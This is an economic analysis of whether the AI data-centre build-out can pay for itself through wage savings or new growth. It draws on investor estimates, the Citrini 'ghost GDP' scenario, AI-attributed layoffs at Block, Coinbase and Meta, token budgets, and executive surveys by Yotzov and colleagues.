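The 15% return comes from the fund manager Vanguard, whose range is 10% to 25%. The 12.6% depreciation rate approximates Alphabet's accounting. About 65% of Alphabet's recent technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years, and the rest went on data centres, for which the table assumes 20 years. Nobody knows yet whether chips will earn money for six years. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs Global Institute analysis, identifies chip life as the most influential variable in the total cost of the build-out, which it estimates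 at about $7.6tn between 2026 and 2031. Nvidia releases a much better chip every year, which shortens the useful life of older ones. But rental prices for its older A100 and H100 chips are still high enough to suggest a useful life of five or six years or more, though the current shortage of computing capacity may explain those prices.

Estimates of the required revenue can therefore differ widely. The Goldman Sachs strategists who forecast $1.2tn of capex for 2027 also calculated, according to الاقتصادية, that the five companies need about $300bn a year in AI revenue to break even. That is close to the bottom row of the table, in which the companies recover their costs over the accounting lives of the assets but earn no return. The strategists may have used another method, but the companies would need considerably more revenue to give shareholders a return.

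AI customers have to pay more than any of these sums, because the price also covers electricity, engineers and research. In the Wachter model, owners of capital receive a third of the AI sector's output, so their $680bn corresponds to $2.04tn of output, about $1.3tn more than before the boom.

**Paying from wages.** Employees' pay is just over half of US national income, according to *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, an article by the American investment adviser Carson Group. With GDP of about $31.5tn in 2026, that is roughly $16tn, so $1tn spent on AI would be about 6% of it. The 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs would earn about $10tn at average pay, and probably more because managers and professionals earn more than average. The $1tn would therefore probably be a tenth or less of what employers pay for this work.

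But companies won't replace staff with AI if all the savings go to the supplier. The 100-person company that shed 20 people saved $2.4m in wages and spent $1m on AI. If every customer saved at that rate, $1tn of AI sales would mean $2.4tn of wage savings, about 15% of all US pay or up to a quarter of pay in the office and professional group. Sales abroad would reduce the American share of those savings, and some of the capex serves advertising and free consumer chatbots, which don't directly replace salaries.

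If companies keep their staff, they have to produce at least $1tn of extra output a year, about 3% of US GDP, to cover the same AI bill. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030 adds 1.6% to GDP (about $500bn), which would fall short even if AI suppliers collected the whole gain, though foreign customers could fill some of the gap. Their substantial scenario adds 8.3% (about $2.6tn), enough to cover the bill and leave customers with more than half of the gain.

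### PIMCO's comparison with the China shock

PIMCO, one of the largest bond investors, published a similar calculation when data for only the first half of 2025 were available. It estimated that $200bn of servers, at $350,000 each, could serve 4.9 billion monthly users, with a plausible range of 2 to 8 billion. If each user brought in $20 a month, the industry would earn about $1.2tn a year, or 4% of US GDP.

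PIMCO estimates that if businesses paid this entirely out of labour savings, labour's share of national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points. It fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, during the "China shock", when American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad. PIMCO considers a 4-point fall too much to expect from efficiency alone and concludes that investors are also counting on new ideas and products, and on AI companies keeping part of the value these create.

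The comparison is useful, but the $1.2tn is what the servers could earn at consumer prices, not what they need to earn. By the 40% rule, $200bn of servers needs to earn only about $80bn a year plus running costs. PIMCO's figure is a test of the future industry sales implied by share prices. It resembles the $1tn payback figure mainly because capex has grown so much since. The assumption that consumers pay $20 a month is also generous, since most use free versions.

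The speed of a fall in labour's share of income matters as much as its size. If the share fell from 52% to 48% over ten years, wages would grow about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. With productivity growth of 2% a year, real pay would still rise by about 1.2% a year. If the same fall took two years, wage growth would be almost 4 percentage points a year below productivity growth, and real pay would drop unless productivity grew faster than that.

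### Three views from Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs employs both optimists and sceptics about the payback, and the optimistic case comes from its economists. In October 2025, Joseph Briggs and colleagues wrote that "anticipated investment levels are sustainable" (reported in Edwards, 2025, *Don't fear the AI bubble*). They estimated that AI's productivity gains in the United States would bring owners of capital revenue with a present value (what future income is worth today) of $8tn, with a plausible range of $5tn to $19tn. They also noted that AI investment was below 1% of GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms.

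Spending has since grown too large for the second argument to hold. Wachter and Wachter put the capex of the five companies at 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, within the range of the earlier booms, although part of the money goes abroad. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Edwards expected capex to grow by 30% in 2026, but it has roughly doubled. The $8tn estimate still looks reasonable next to a build-out of $7.6tn, especially as it covers only American gains and the costs are spread over six years. If the gain were $5tn, it would be unclear whether it covered the cost. The estimate also measures the gain to all owners of capital, including shareholders of companies that use AI, so the suppliers could lose money even if it were right. Briggs and colleagues wrote that the eventual winners were less clear.

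George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute and a self-described extreme believer in AI, doubts that AI companies can earn back their spending just by taking over existing business. In the June podcast with Covello, Lee said that the profits they could capture across existing industries would add up to less than the $7tn to $8tn they are likely to spend. He concludes that AI has to create "net new economic activity", as the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions did. This is the growth outcome, although Lee is arguing about the size of the market and says little about jobs. Existing profits exclude wages, which are a cost to employers, so an AI supplier could in principle be paid out of payrolls without taking profits from anyone. Lee's conclusion therefore does not quite follow unless the savings on labour are also too small.

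Lee also questions whether the companies that buy AI will profit from it. The first in an industry to use it well may cut its costs and earn more, but its rivals will catch up, and competition may then force them all to pass the whole saving on to customers. A company that doesn't adopt AI does even worse, since its costs stay high while prices fall. Lower prices can add jobs but hurt shareholders, so the growth outcome that keeps the most people at work may be one in which companies that buy AI earn no extra profit from it.

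Covello's position is that costs have outrun returns. "We've gotten further away from that over the last couple years," Covello said in the Goldman Sachs podcast of making money from AI. The chip companies collect nearly all the profit, and the companies that buy the chips, build the models or use them mostly lose money. In Covello's 16 years of covering chip makers, they had always done well when their customers did well, and this time they are doing well at their customers' expense. Covello gives several reasons for the poor returns:

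- Companies fear that a rival will find a profitable use first, so they spend ahead of any evidence.
- Many put agents to work on data that is badly organised or split between departments, and get wrong or incomplete answers.
- A business may suddenly have to spend $50m on a new model that it had not planned for, just to keep up.
- In nearly every outside survey, ordinary employees see smaller gains from AI than their executives expected.

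Covello gave no figures for the claim that companies lose more on AI than they did two years ago, and made it in June 2026, before the latest models were released. Covello also acknowledges having underestimated in 2024 how widely consumers would adopt AI and how much the technology would improve, and having wrongly expected cloud companies to cut their capex if their shares lagged the market. The shares did lag, but the companies increased their spending. Lee replied that coding agents had found a real market only at the end of 2025, and that model companies reached in three years the revenue that cloud computing took 15 years or more to earn. Lee expects the largest gains at young companies that organise themselves around AI from the start, with older ones following more slowly.

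Even so, accounting explains part of what Covello describes. Suppose a cloud company buys $6m of chips. At the gross margin of about 75% that Lee and Greenbaum give for Nvidia's data-centre chips, the seller books $4.5m of gross profit at once. The buyer spreads the cost over six years and records $1m a year. Their combined profit is therefore $3.5m higher in the first year than it would have been without the purchase, even if nobody has bought any AI, and $1m lower in each of the next five. As long as capex keeps rising, it lifts the technology industry's total profits. To judge the payback, investors have to look at what the users of AI pay and what they get for it. *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) treats business customers as the decisive test for the same reason.

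### The "ghost GDP" scenario

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah of Lotus Technology Management published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a thought experiment about what happens if companies pay for AI entirely out of wages. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and they stressed that it was not their main forecast. Carson Group summarised the plot in a reply at the end of February 2026.

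In Citrini's scenario, companies dismiss white-collar staff and put most of the savings into more AI, so AI infrastructure companies flourish. AI agents also constantly compare prices, which ruins businesses that depend on commissions and on customers who never cancel, such as delivery apps, estate agents, insurance brokers and card payment companies. Former professionals take service jobs and gig work, pushing down wages there too. The best-paid fifth of households account for about 65% of consumer spending, so when they lose income, spending falls and the $13tn mortgage market comes under strain. By mid-2028 unemployment stands at 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Yet productivity is growing faster than at any time since the 1950s, and nominal GDP is growing at a mid-to-high single-digit annual rate. Citrini calls the extra output "ghost GDP" because it appears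 in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

On Monday 23 February many share prices fell sharply as investors digested the essay. Many things move share prices on any one day, but the essay's scenario gave investors a reason to sell shares as well as to worry about workers, because software makers and middlemen are among the first businesses to suffer in it.

Sonu Varghese, chief macro strategist at Carson Group, replied that the scenario contradicts itself. National accounts measure the same total as what the economy produces, what people and companies earn from it, and what buyers spend on it. Any income from output that doesn't go to employees must therefore go to someone else, mainly the owners of companies. If nobody buys the output, companies are left with unsold stock and stop producing it.

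Suppose national income is 100, of which pay is 52, company profits are 10 and everything else (taxes, rent, interest, small business income, depreciation) is 38. If income grows by 8% in a year while pay falls by 10% to 46.8 and everything else stays at 38, profits have to reach 23.2, which is 2.3 times their old level. If workers cut their spending by four-fifths of their lost pay, or about 4.2, other spending must rise by about 12.2. For the US economy that means an extra $3.8tn a year, roughly three and a half times what the five largest companies may invest in 2027 and more than the $3.2tn a year of AI investment in Wachter and Wachter's most extreme scenario. Spending on chips from Taiwan or South Korea would not help, because it adds to output in those countries and not in the United States.

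Varghese makes the same point with questions. Owners of AI companies can only consume so much, and they have no reason to build more data centres for customers who are out of work. Large cloud companies also earn part of their revenue from advertising, which falls when people stop buying. In Citrini's memo, private lenders are also in trouble, which leaves few sources of money for more capex. The scenario would also not be a recession, because falling prices combined with GDP growth of 5% to 10% would mean even faster growth after inflation.

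The memo's recession contradicts its growth figures. High unemployment and high growth can go together, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, although their model leaves out any shortage of spending. A consistent version of Citrini's story has to drop either the recession or the high growth. If capital owners invest or spend the income that workers lose, GDP grows fast and the harm is in how income is distributed. If they don't, GDP stagnates or shrinks, and AI suppliers lose the sales that were supposed to repay their investment.

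Some of Varghese's other objections are weaker. Varghese argues that the stock market would fall while total profits soared only if interest rates were much higher. But investors also pay less for each dollar of profit when they see more risk or doubt that the profits will last. Varghese also argues from history that workers share in productivity growth, since real wages rose faster in the productivity booms of 1996–2004 and 2023–24 than in other periods. Growth in real hourly pay equals productivity growth minus whatever goes into wider profit margins. In the first three quarters of 2025, productivity grew at more than 2% and almost all the gain went to margins, which Varghese puts down largely to tariffs and noisy data. That episode is short, but it is the most recent in the comparison, and companies were already buying AI.

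The memo barely covers how governments would respond. If unemployment reached 10% and prices were falling, Carson Group expects the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates to zero or below and Congress would send money to households, who would spend it. This would support demand, though it would not restore the jobs people had lost.

Varghese is more worried about job losses after an ordinary investment bust. Railways in the 1870s and telecoms in the 1990s both built more than customers could use at the time, and investment then collapsed. If AI capex collapses too, the economy will lose that spending, and companies that cut staff in the recession may use AI instead of rehiring when it ends. Labour substitution would then happen while AI's suppliers were failing to earn their money back. Carson Group did not expect a bust in 2026, or necessarily in 2027. If the five companies cut capex from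 $755bn to its 2025 level, they would spend $374bn less, or about 1.2% of US GDP, although part of the cut would be to imported chips.

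## AI budgets, layoffs and what companies say they are doing

Companies sometimes explain publicly how they expect to recoup their AI spending, usually on an earnings call or in a layoff memo. These statements resemble medical case reports, which can show that a patient recovered after a treatment, but not how often that happens or whether the treatment caused it. Executives also know that shareholders, remaining staff and the people laid off will read the explanation, so the stated reason for a layoff may be incomplete.

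### Spotify kept its staff, Block and Coinbase cut jobs

Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of the music service Spotify, said on an earnings call on 28 April 2026 that a business can turn AI "straight into cost savings and cut headcount", or keep roughly the same number of people and do more (quoted in Landymore, *CEOs Say AI Gives Them Only Two Options*). Spotify chose the second option.

Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports that Spotify's first-quarter revenue rose 14% at constant exchange rates to €4.5bn, while headcount fell slightly to 7,258. Söderström told analysts that Spotify was spending more on computing per employee because it saw "tremendous return in terms of productivity". Currency movements and a €49m benefit from social charges helped reduce reported operating expenses by 5%, but underlying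 expenses rose 17%, mainly because of spending on marketing, cloud computing and AI.

These figures are consistent with the growth outcome but don't establish it. Revenue from paying subscribers rose by about 15% and average revenue per subscriber by 5.7%, so more than a third of that growth came from subscribers paying more, which probably has little to do with faster programmers. Part of the computing bill also goes on training Spotify's own models, which provides a product feature rather than help for staff. Companies whose sales grow by 14% also often hire. If Spotify would have added people without AI, its flat headcount is partly labour substitution, even though nobody lost a job.

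Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February that it would cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, justified the cuts by saying that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools "can do more and do it better" (Fortune, 2026). The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) in March that Block had set no target percentage, and that managers had planned the cuts from the bottom up while protecting platform reliability, regulatory compliance and the products meant to bring growth.

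Block has kept growing since the layoffs. Its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) rose 24% year on year in the last quarter of 2025, before the cuts. In 2026 it rose 27% in the first quarter, according to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), 25% in the second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026), and 22% in the third. The layoffs did no visible harm to sales, but they didn't speed up growth either. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring costs, rose 92% in the third quarter to $923m. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19bn. A lender can expand its loans without many extra staff whether or not it uses AI.

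Block's savings are smaller than the headcount figure suggests. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) puts the cost of the restructuring at about $495m and reports that product development spending fell by 11% in the third quarter, to $636m. That saves about $79m a quarter, or $315m a year. Either most of the cuts fell in other departments, or Block now spends more on each remaining developer, including on AI.

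Block's most direct evidence about productivity is that each engineer made over 2.5 times as many changes to its live code in mid-April as in January. The layoffs came in between, so part of the rise may reflect the smaller number of engineers. If Block dismissed 40% of its engineers, total code changes rose by about 50% (0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5). An AI tool called Builderbot made 15% of the changes almost on its own. Incidents after a code change were down by more than 70% on a year earlier and more than 40% on the previous quarter. This implies that the rate had already roughly halved by the end of 2025, when Block still had its full staff.

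Block rehired only about four laid-off employees within a few weeks, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of them said the company had blamed a clerical error.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced in early May that it would cut about 700 employees, or 14% of its staff, at a cost of $50m to $60m. Chief executive Brian Armstrong said the company was making the cuts because the crypto market was down and AI had created a new way of working, according to CBS News. Fortune (2026) reported that Coinbase planned to have no more than five layers of staff below the chief executive, and to replace people who only manage with "player-coaches" who also do the work. Some teams could consist of one person directing AI agents.

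Coinbase had made similar cuts before without mentioning AI. It cut 18% of its staff in June 2022 and another 20% in January 2023, both during crypto slumps, according to Bitcoin Magazine. A 14% cut in another slump would therefore not be unusual even without AI. Coinbase's later results will not show whether AI explains the 14% cut, because its revenue depends heavily on how much crypto people trade.

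### Cutting jobs to pay for AI

A company can also cut jobs to free money for AI, whether or not AI can do the work of the people who leave. Interview Query's *NBER* reports that Mike Cannon-Brookes, co-founder of the software company Atlassian, said its 1,600 job cuts would "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales".

In the 100-person company from the first section, staff cost $120,000 each and the AI bill is $1m a year, so dismissing nine people pays for it. If AI hasn't yet made anyone more productive, revenue falls from $20m to $18.2m and the company is worse off. If the 25% productivity gain then arrives and customers buy the extra output, revenue rises to about $22.8m. The same decision would look like failed labour substitution in the first year and like growth a year or two later.

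Reuters reported in mid-March that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its staff, and has also reported on a company memo about cutting 8,000 jobs. If each of those jobs cost Meta $400,000 a year including shares, which is a guess, the cuts would save $3.2bn a year. Meta's capital expenditure is set to rise by about $68bn in 2026, so the saving would cover about 5% of the increase.

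The cuts have a larger effect on reported profit. If Meta spread the extra $68bn over six years, it would record about $11bn of additional cost a year, and the layoffs would offset more than a quarter of that. The layoffs can soften the data centres' effect on earnings but cannot pay for building them. Landymore reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in the spring that the company did not know what its optimal size would be.

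*Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, of businesses with annual revenue of at least $250m. Of these, 54% planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and fewer staff in sales, general and administrative jobs. A quarter had found money by saving on headcount or consultants, 23% had moved it from budgets outside IT, 15% had cut other software, and 46% had added new money. Only 4% had paid for it with savings from AI they already used.

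About six times as many companies had paid for AI by saving on people or consultants as by reinvesting savings from AI. The ratio is rough because Gartner put employees and consultants in one category. Still, if layoffs mostly followed successful automation, far more than 4% of companies would probably have savings from AI to spend.

### Token spending against payroll

Spending on tokens competes with payroll more directly than spending on data centres does, because the manager who pays for a team's tokens often pays its salaries from the same budget. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has proposed a benchmark of tokens worth half an engineer's salary. Nvidia profits when customers use more tokens, so Huang has an interest in promoting a high figure, but some teams already spend more than that. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, told Axios' *AI can cost more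 than human workers now* that computing cost Catanzaro's team far more than its employees did. The team does AI research, so its costs are a poor guide to those of departments such as accounts.

If tokens add a share t to the cost of an engineer, each engineer has to produce 1 + t times as much for the cost of a unit of output to stay the same. If the budget is fixed, it pays for 1/(1 + t) times as many engineers. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the full cost of a senior engineer at $224,000 a year, which gives the following:

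| Token spending | Per engineer a year | Extra output needed to break even | Engineers the same budget pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median company | $137 | 0.06% | 100 of 100 |
| A start-up with seven developers | $36,000 | 16% | 86 |
| Top 1% of companies | $89,000 | 40% | 71 |
| Half the cost of an engineer | $112,000 | 50% | 67 |

The median company could hardly have cut jobs to pay for AI spending of $137 per person. For the top spenders, the required gain is larger than the 15% to 30% measured in most workplace experiments, though those experiments mostly tested older models and lighter use. Respondents to METR's survey who thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 would easily exceed the required gain if they were right.

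Tunguz describes the $89,000 as spending per engineer, but it comes from the payments company Ramp's index for June 2026, which counts all employees. If half the staff are engineers and they use nearly all the tokens, spending per engineer is closer to $180,000, or 80% of their cost. Spending by the top 1% was growing by 14.1% a month, and at that rate it would increase almost fivefold in a year.

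Tunguz's three scenarios for AI spending in 2029 range from $106,000 to $596,000 per engineer. The lowest assumes that falling token prices are the dominant factor. Tunguz supports this by claiming that prices have fallen tenfold a year for three years, but the example given, a fall from $30 to under $3 per million tokens between March 2023 and 2026, is about tenfold over the whole period. Falling token prices therefore restrain spending less than Tunguz suggests.

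Companies have struggled to budget for AI. Uber's chief technology officer used up the whole 2026 AI budget well before the end of the year because of token costs, according to an article in The Information that Axios cites. For *The Pulse*, Gergely interviewed developers and managers at 15 companies in the spring. At two companies, token spending had risen about tenfold in six months. Around half of the respondents said their companies were letting spending rise and starting to measure the results, while others set caps or switched to cheaper models. Some developers at a late-stage financial technology company were spending $500 a day. Their colleagues still had to review the code, and that review had become the bottleneck.

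In these interviews, spending on tokens seems to come more at the expense of future hires than of current staff. An engineer at a company of about 8,000 people wondered whether it would respond to the token bill by limiting use, choosing cheaper models or hiring less. A manager at a healthcare company of about 500 said its traffic had grown more than tenfold in a year with the same team. Gergely found a similar pattern at several start-ups, which no longer needed to hire to keep up with growth. The accounts are anonymous and the sample is small, but a growing company has a clear reason to cut back on hiring first, since that involves no severance pay.

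George Sivulka, founder of the AI company Hebbia, argues that "for the first time in history, humans are cheaper than software" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'You just hired a million bad employees'*). He says few employees can describe a task clearly enough for an agent, so agents call themselves repeatedly to correct for bad instructions, and he thinks 80% of tokens achieve nothing. The bank UBS estimated in the summer that token costs were a concern for about 60% of organisations, and Uber has introduced spending limits.

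Sivulka still expects well-managed tokens to be cheaper than people at scale, and Hebbia sells AI to large companies, so the argument is partly a case for better tools. It also dates from July. Since then, the upper bound on AI's cost per accepted project on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index has fallen from well above the professional's average fee to well below it. For that kind of work, the claim that humans are cheaper was defensible in the summer but probably wrong by the end of the year, at least if checking the results adds little to the cost.

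### What the layoff counts measure

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Employers in the United States attributed 120,136 announced job cuts to AI through September 2026, about 21% of all cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) puts the total through November at 142,393, which is still about 21% of all cuts and up 160% from the same period of 2025.

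AI's share of announced job cuts has risen partly because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 692,510 cuts of all kinds through November, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government cuts fell by 92%, which accounts for more than half of the decline. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the AI share would be about 12%.

Challenger counts the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. It does not check whether the jobs disappear or whether AI does the work afterwards. It counts a multi-year plan in full when the company announces it. In November employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, up from 1,265 in October. Procter & Gamble, one of the employers that named AI, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Companies in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, so this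 one plan may account for most of November's AI figure. The plan mainly concerns making and shipping consumer goods, which is not knowledge work.

A few large announcements can sharply move the monthly count of AI cuts. May, with a record 38,579, and November together make up 42% of the year's total. Monthly changes in the count are therefore a poor measure of how quickly companies are automating.

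The count also leaves out a lot of possible substitution. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that such a count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in April that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI replaces individual jobs. On that reading, many of the counted layoffs were made to fund AI, like the cases described above, and the figure includes both these and jobs that AI took over, without separating them.

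### Returns and share prices after the cuts

In an earlier survey of 350 executives, Gartner found that about 80% of the companies using AI agents and similar tools had cut staff, but it found no link between the cuts and better returns on AI. If companies dismissed people because AI could do their work, those that cut should earn a better return than those that didn't.

The test is weak because 80% of companies are in one group, which leaves only about 70 for comparison. If around half of the executives in each group reported good returns, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The survey also can't show how many of the companies would have cut staff without AI. Still, it is evidence against the idea that cutting jobs is a reliable way to get good returns from AI, because a large advantage would probably have shown up.

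Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh reached a harsher conclusion in August, in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Ma and colleagues combined millions of Glassdoor employee reviews with company accounts and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs, all from US public companies over about five years. The study covers more than 3,200 firms, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), and its six measures include the share of staff with AI skills, hiring, retention, and what employees and executives think of AI.

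Ma finds that AI-related job cuts become more frequent as announcements of AI investment do, and that some companies cut jobs before investing, to free up capital. Comments about AI in the reviews are much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Employees' attitudes to AI are among the strongest predictors of a firm's productivity, while executives' optimism has no measurable relationship with it. Ma infers that layoffs make employees fear AI and therefore use it less well, which cancels out the gains.

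Each link in that chain is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Employees at a thriving company may like AI because the company is thriving, and people who write reviews after a round of layoffs are likely to be unhappy about most things. Announcements of AI investment and of AI layoffs have both become more common since 2023, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The finding that some companies cut first is stronger, because it is about the order of events, and it fits Gartner's figures on how companies fund AI.

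Ma also found that the average share price return after an AI-related layoff announcement was close to zero, and that the reaction to more than half of the announcements was negative or close to zero. The layoffs may still have had value, since investors may have already expected them. An announcement can also signal both that costs will fall, which pushes the share price up, and that managers see less work ahead, which pushes it down.

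Block is the best-known exception. Its shares closed at $54.53 before it announced the cuts, reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading and were up 17% the next morning, according to Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*. Block's loss per share implies about 594 million shares, so the 17% rise added roughly $5.5bn to its market value. If each of the 4,000 people cut cost $250,000 a year, Block saves $1bn a year before tax, and the rise was worth less than six years of those savings.

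That seems low if the savings are permanent and high if Block has to hire people back or spend much of the money on tokens. But Block also reported strong quarterly results and raised its profit forecast that evening, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the layoffs.

### AI as an excuse

Many critics suspect that executives blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Block's history supports them. One critic quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that Block's headcount grew from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 at the end of 2022. Even after the layoffs, it has about 6,000 employees, roughly 50% more than in 2019. Dorsey admitted over-hiring during the pandemic, but replied that Block had corrected this in mid-2024 and had since taken on more complex businesses, such as lending and banking.

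A company can also survive deep staff cuts without AI. Elon Musk cut about 80% of the staff of Twitter, now X, mostly before coding agents existed, and the service kept running. For executives, AI is a more flattering explanation for layoffs than over-hiring or weak sales, but the share prices in Ma's study suggest that investors don't usually reward it.

The suspicion is harder to support as a general rule. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, describes AI's effect on total employment as probably small, though AI could still be replacing labour at particular companies. If its manager's account is accurate, the healthcare company that handled ten times the traffic with the same team is an example, and it would not appear in a count of layoffs.

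A company's hiring and output after a layoff help to show why it cut jobs. A company that cut jobs only to pay for AI will soon run short of people wherever AI can't yet do the work, and will have to rehire or accept lower output. Ford has hired experienced engineers to work alongside its AI systems, which suggests that it had relied on AI too early. An overstaffed company can grow for a while after a layoff, but has to hire again once its remaining staff are fully occupied. A company where AI does the work can keep growing without hiring. Block has grown for three quarters with almost no reported rehiring, so paying for AI is unlikely to be the main reason for its cuts, but three quarters is too short a period to tell whether it was overstaffed or AI is doing the work.

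The size of the cuts also helps in estimating how much of them AI could explain. To produce the same output after cutting 40% of its staff, Block needed a productivity gain of 67%. Workplace experiments have found gains of 15% to 30%, which would allow Block to cut 13% to 23% of jobs if they held across the whole company. AI of early 2026 could therefore plausibly account for between a third and somewhat over half of Block's layoffs. The rest would have to come from slack, work that Block stopped doing or unusually good use of AI. Coinbase's 14% cut requires a gain of only 16%, so AI could explain all of it, but so could the slump in the crypto market.

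## What executives report in surveys

Surveys of executives reach companies that bought a few AI subscriptions and never mentioned them in public, as well as those that discuss AI in layoff memos and earnings calls. Researchers can ask all of them how AI has changed their sales per employee and their headcount. In principle, those two answers are enough to tell labour substitution from growth.

Economists have also turned to managers because other forecasts disagree widely. Princeton (2026), summarising a February talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who projects growth of 10% to 20% a year, with Daron Acemoglu, who expects about 0.5% in total over a decade. Bloom argues that managers' expectations for their own companies may be the best data available because there is no clear precedent.

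### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Bloom co-wrote the survey behind that argument. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University run the standing panels to which the respondents belong. Members of the American and British panels are unpaid, and staff first telephone them to confirm who they are. In paid online surveys of such specialised groups, impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents.

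Executives answered in November 2025 in the US, early December in Australia, November to January in the UK and January 2026 in Germany. Overall, 69% of companies used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The definition of AI was broad, including robotics, image processing and self-driving vehicles, and only 41% of companies used language models to generate text. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025. Part of the gap is because Yotzov and colleagues mostly weight companies by employment, while the Census figure gives every business equal weight regardless of size.

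In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives reported that AI had not affected their headcount over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues gave both shares as "over 80%" in the first version of their paper, in February, and revised them in March. The average effect was a 0.29% gain in productivity and essentially no change in employment.

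These answers are believable given how little people used AI. Executives used it for 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. American employees, whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed separately, averaged 1.8 hours. If an hour with AI produced as much as an hour and a quarter without it, an employee gained 27 minutes a week, or about 1% of a 40-hour week. Sales vary by far more than that for other reasons, so executives who reported "no effect" may often have been unable to see one.

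The same executives expected AI to have much more effect over the next three years. About 37% expected it to raise productivity, although 60% still expected no effect. On employment, 26% expected a cut, about 11% expected an increase, and 63% expected no effect.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% | +0.8% |
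| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% | +1.1% |
| UK executives | +1.9% | −1.4% | +0.5% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% | +1.4% |

Apart from rounding, the output figures follow from the other two columns by the identity in the first section. Across the four countries, executives expected on average to take about half of the productivity gain as lower headcount and half as extra output. Companies differ a great deal, so few of them may have planned an even split. British executives expected to take about three-quarters of the gain as lower headcount. Those in Germany and Australia expected a smaller productivity gain, 0.9%, and much smaller changes in headcount, which Yotzov and colleagues think may reflect stricter labour laws.

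The averages also depend on how the researchers turned categories into numbers. Executives could choose no change, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or a rise or fall of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted the smaller changes as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%, so Block's 40% cut would count as 7.5%. If the 8% of executives who expected a cut of more than 5% had all expected a 20% cut, the average expected fall in employment would be 1.7% instead of 0.7%.

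Only the British panel had answered the same questions before, between February and April 2025. Executives then expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% and cut employment by 0.8%. By the winter, they expected 1.9% and 1.4%, so the expected gain in output fell from 0.7% to 0.5%. They expected all of the additional productivity gain to come from having fewer staff. Over the same months, the share of British companies using AI rose from 61% to 71%, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The changes in expectations are only a few tenths of a point, so a third round would be needed before drawing firm conclusions from them.

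Some British executives also said how they would reduce headcount. They expected around two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, and the rest from more existing staff leaving. The sub-sample is small and from January 2026 only, but the result fits what Gergely heard from growing technology companies in the spring.

Oddly, the British industries that expected the largest job cuts from AI were wholesale and retail (2%) and accommodation and food (1.8%), which do little knowledge work. Accommodation and food companies also expected much smaller productivity gains than average, so their answers, taken literally, imply that AI would reduce their sales. More likely, some of them were thinking of other reasons to employ fewer people.

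The gains executives expected in late 2025 are too small for investors. In America, a 1.1% increase in output is worth about $350bn a year, and 1.2% of pay is about $190bn. Even if AI suppliers could collect the entire $540bn, it would cover little more than half of the roughly $980bn a year that the five largest spenders may need to earn on their data centres. Foreign customers would add to the total, but either executives underestimated the gains or the companies building data centres invested too much.

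### Employees expect more jobs

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers. The workers expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2%. The workers also expected a smaller productivity gain than the executives did.

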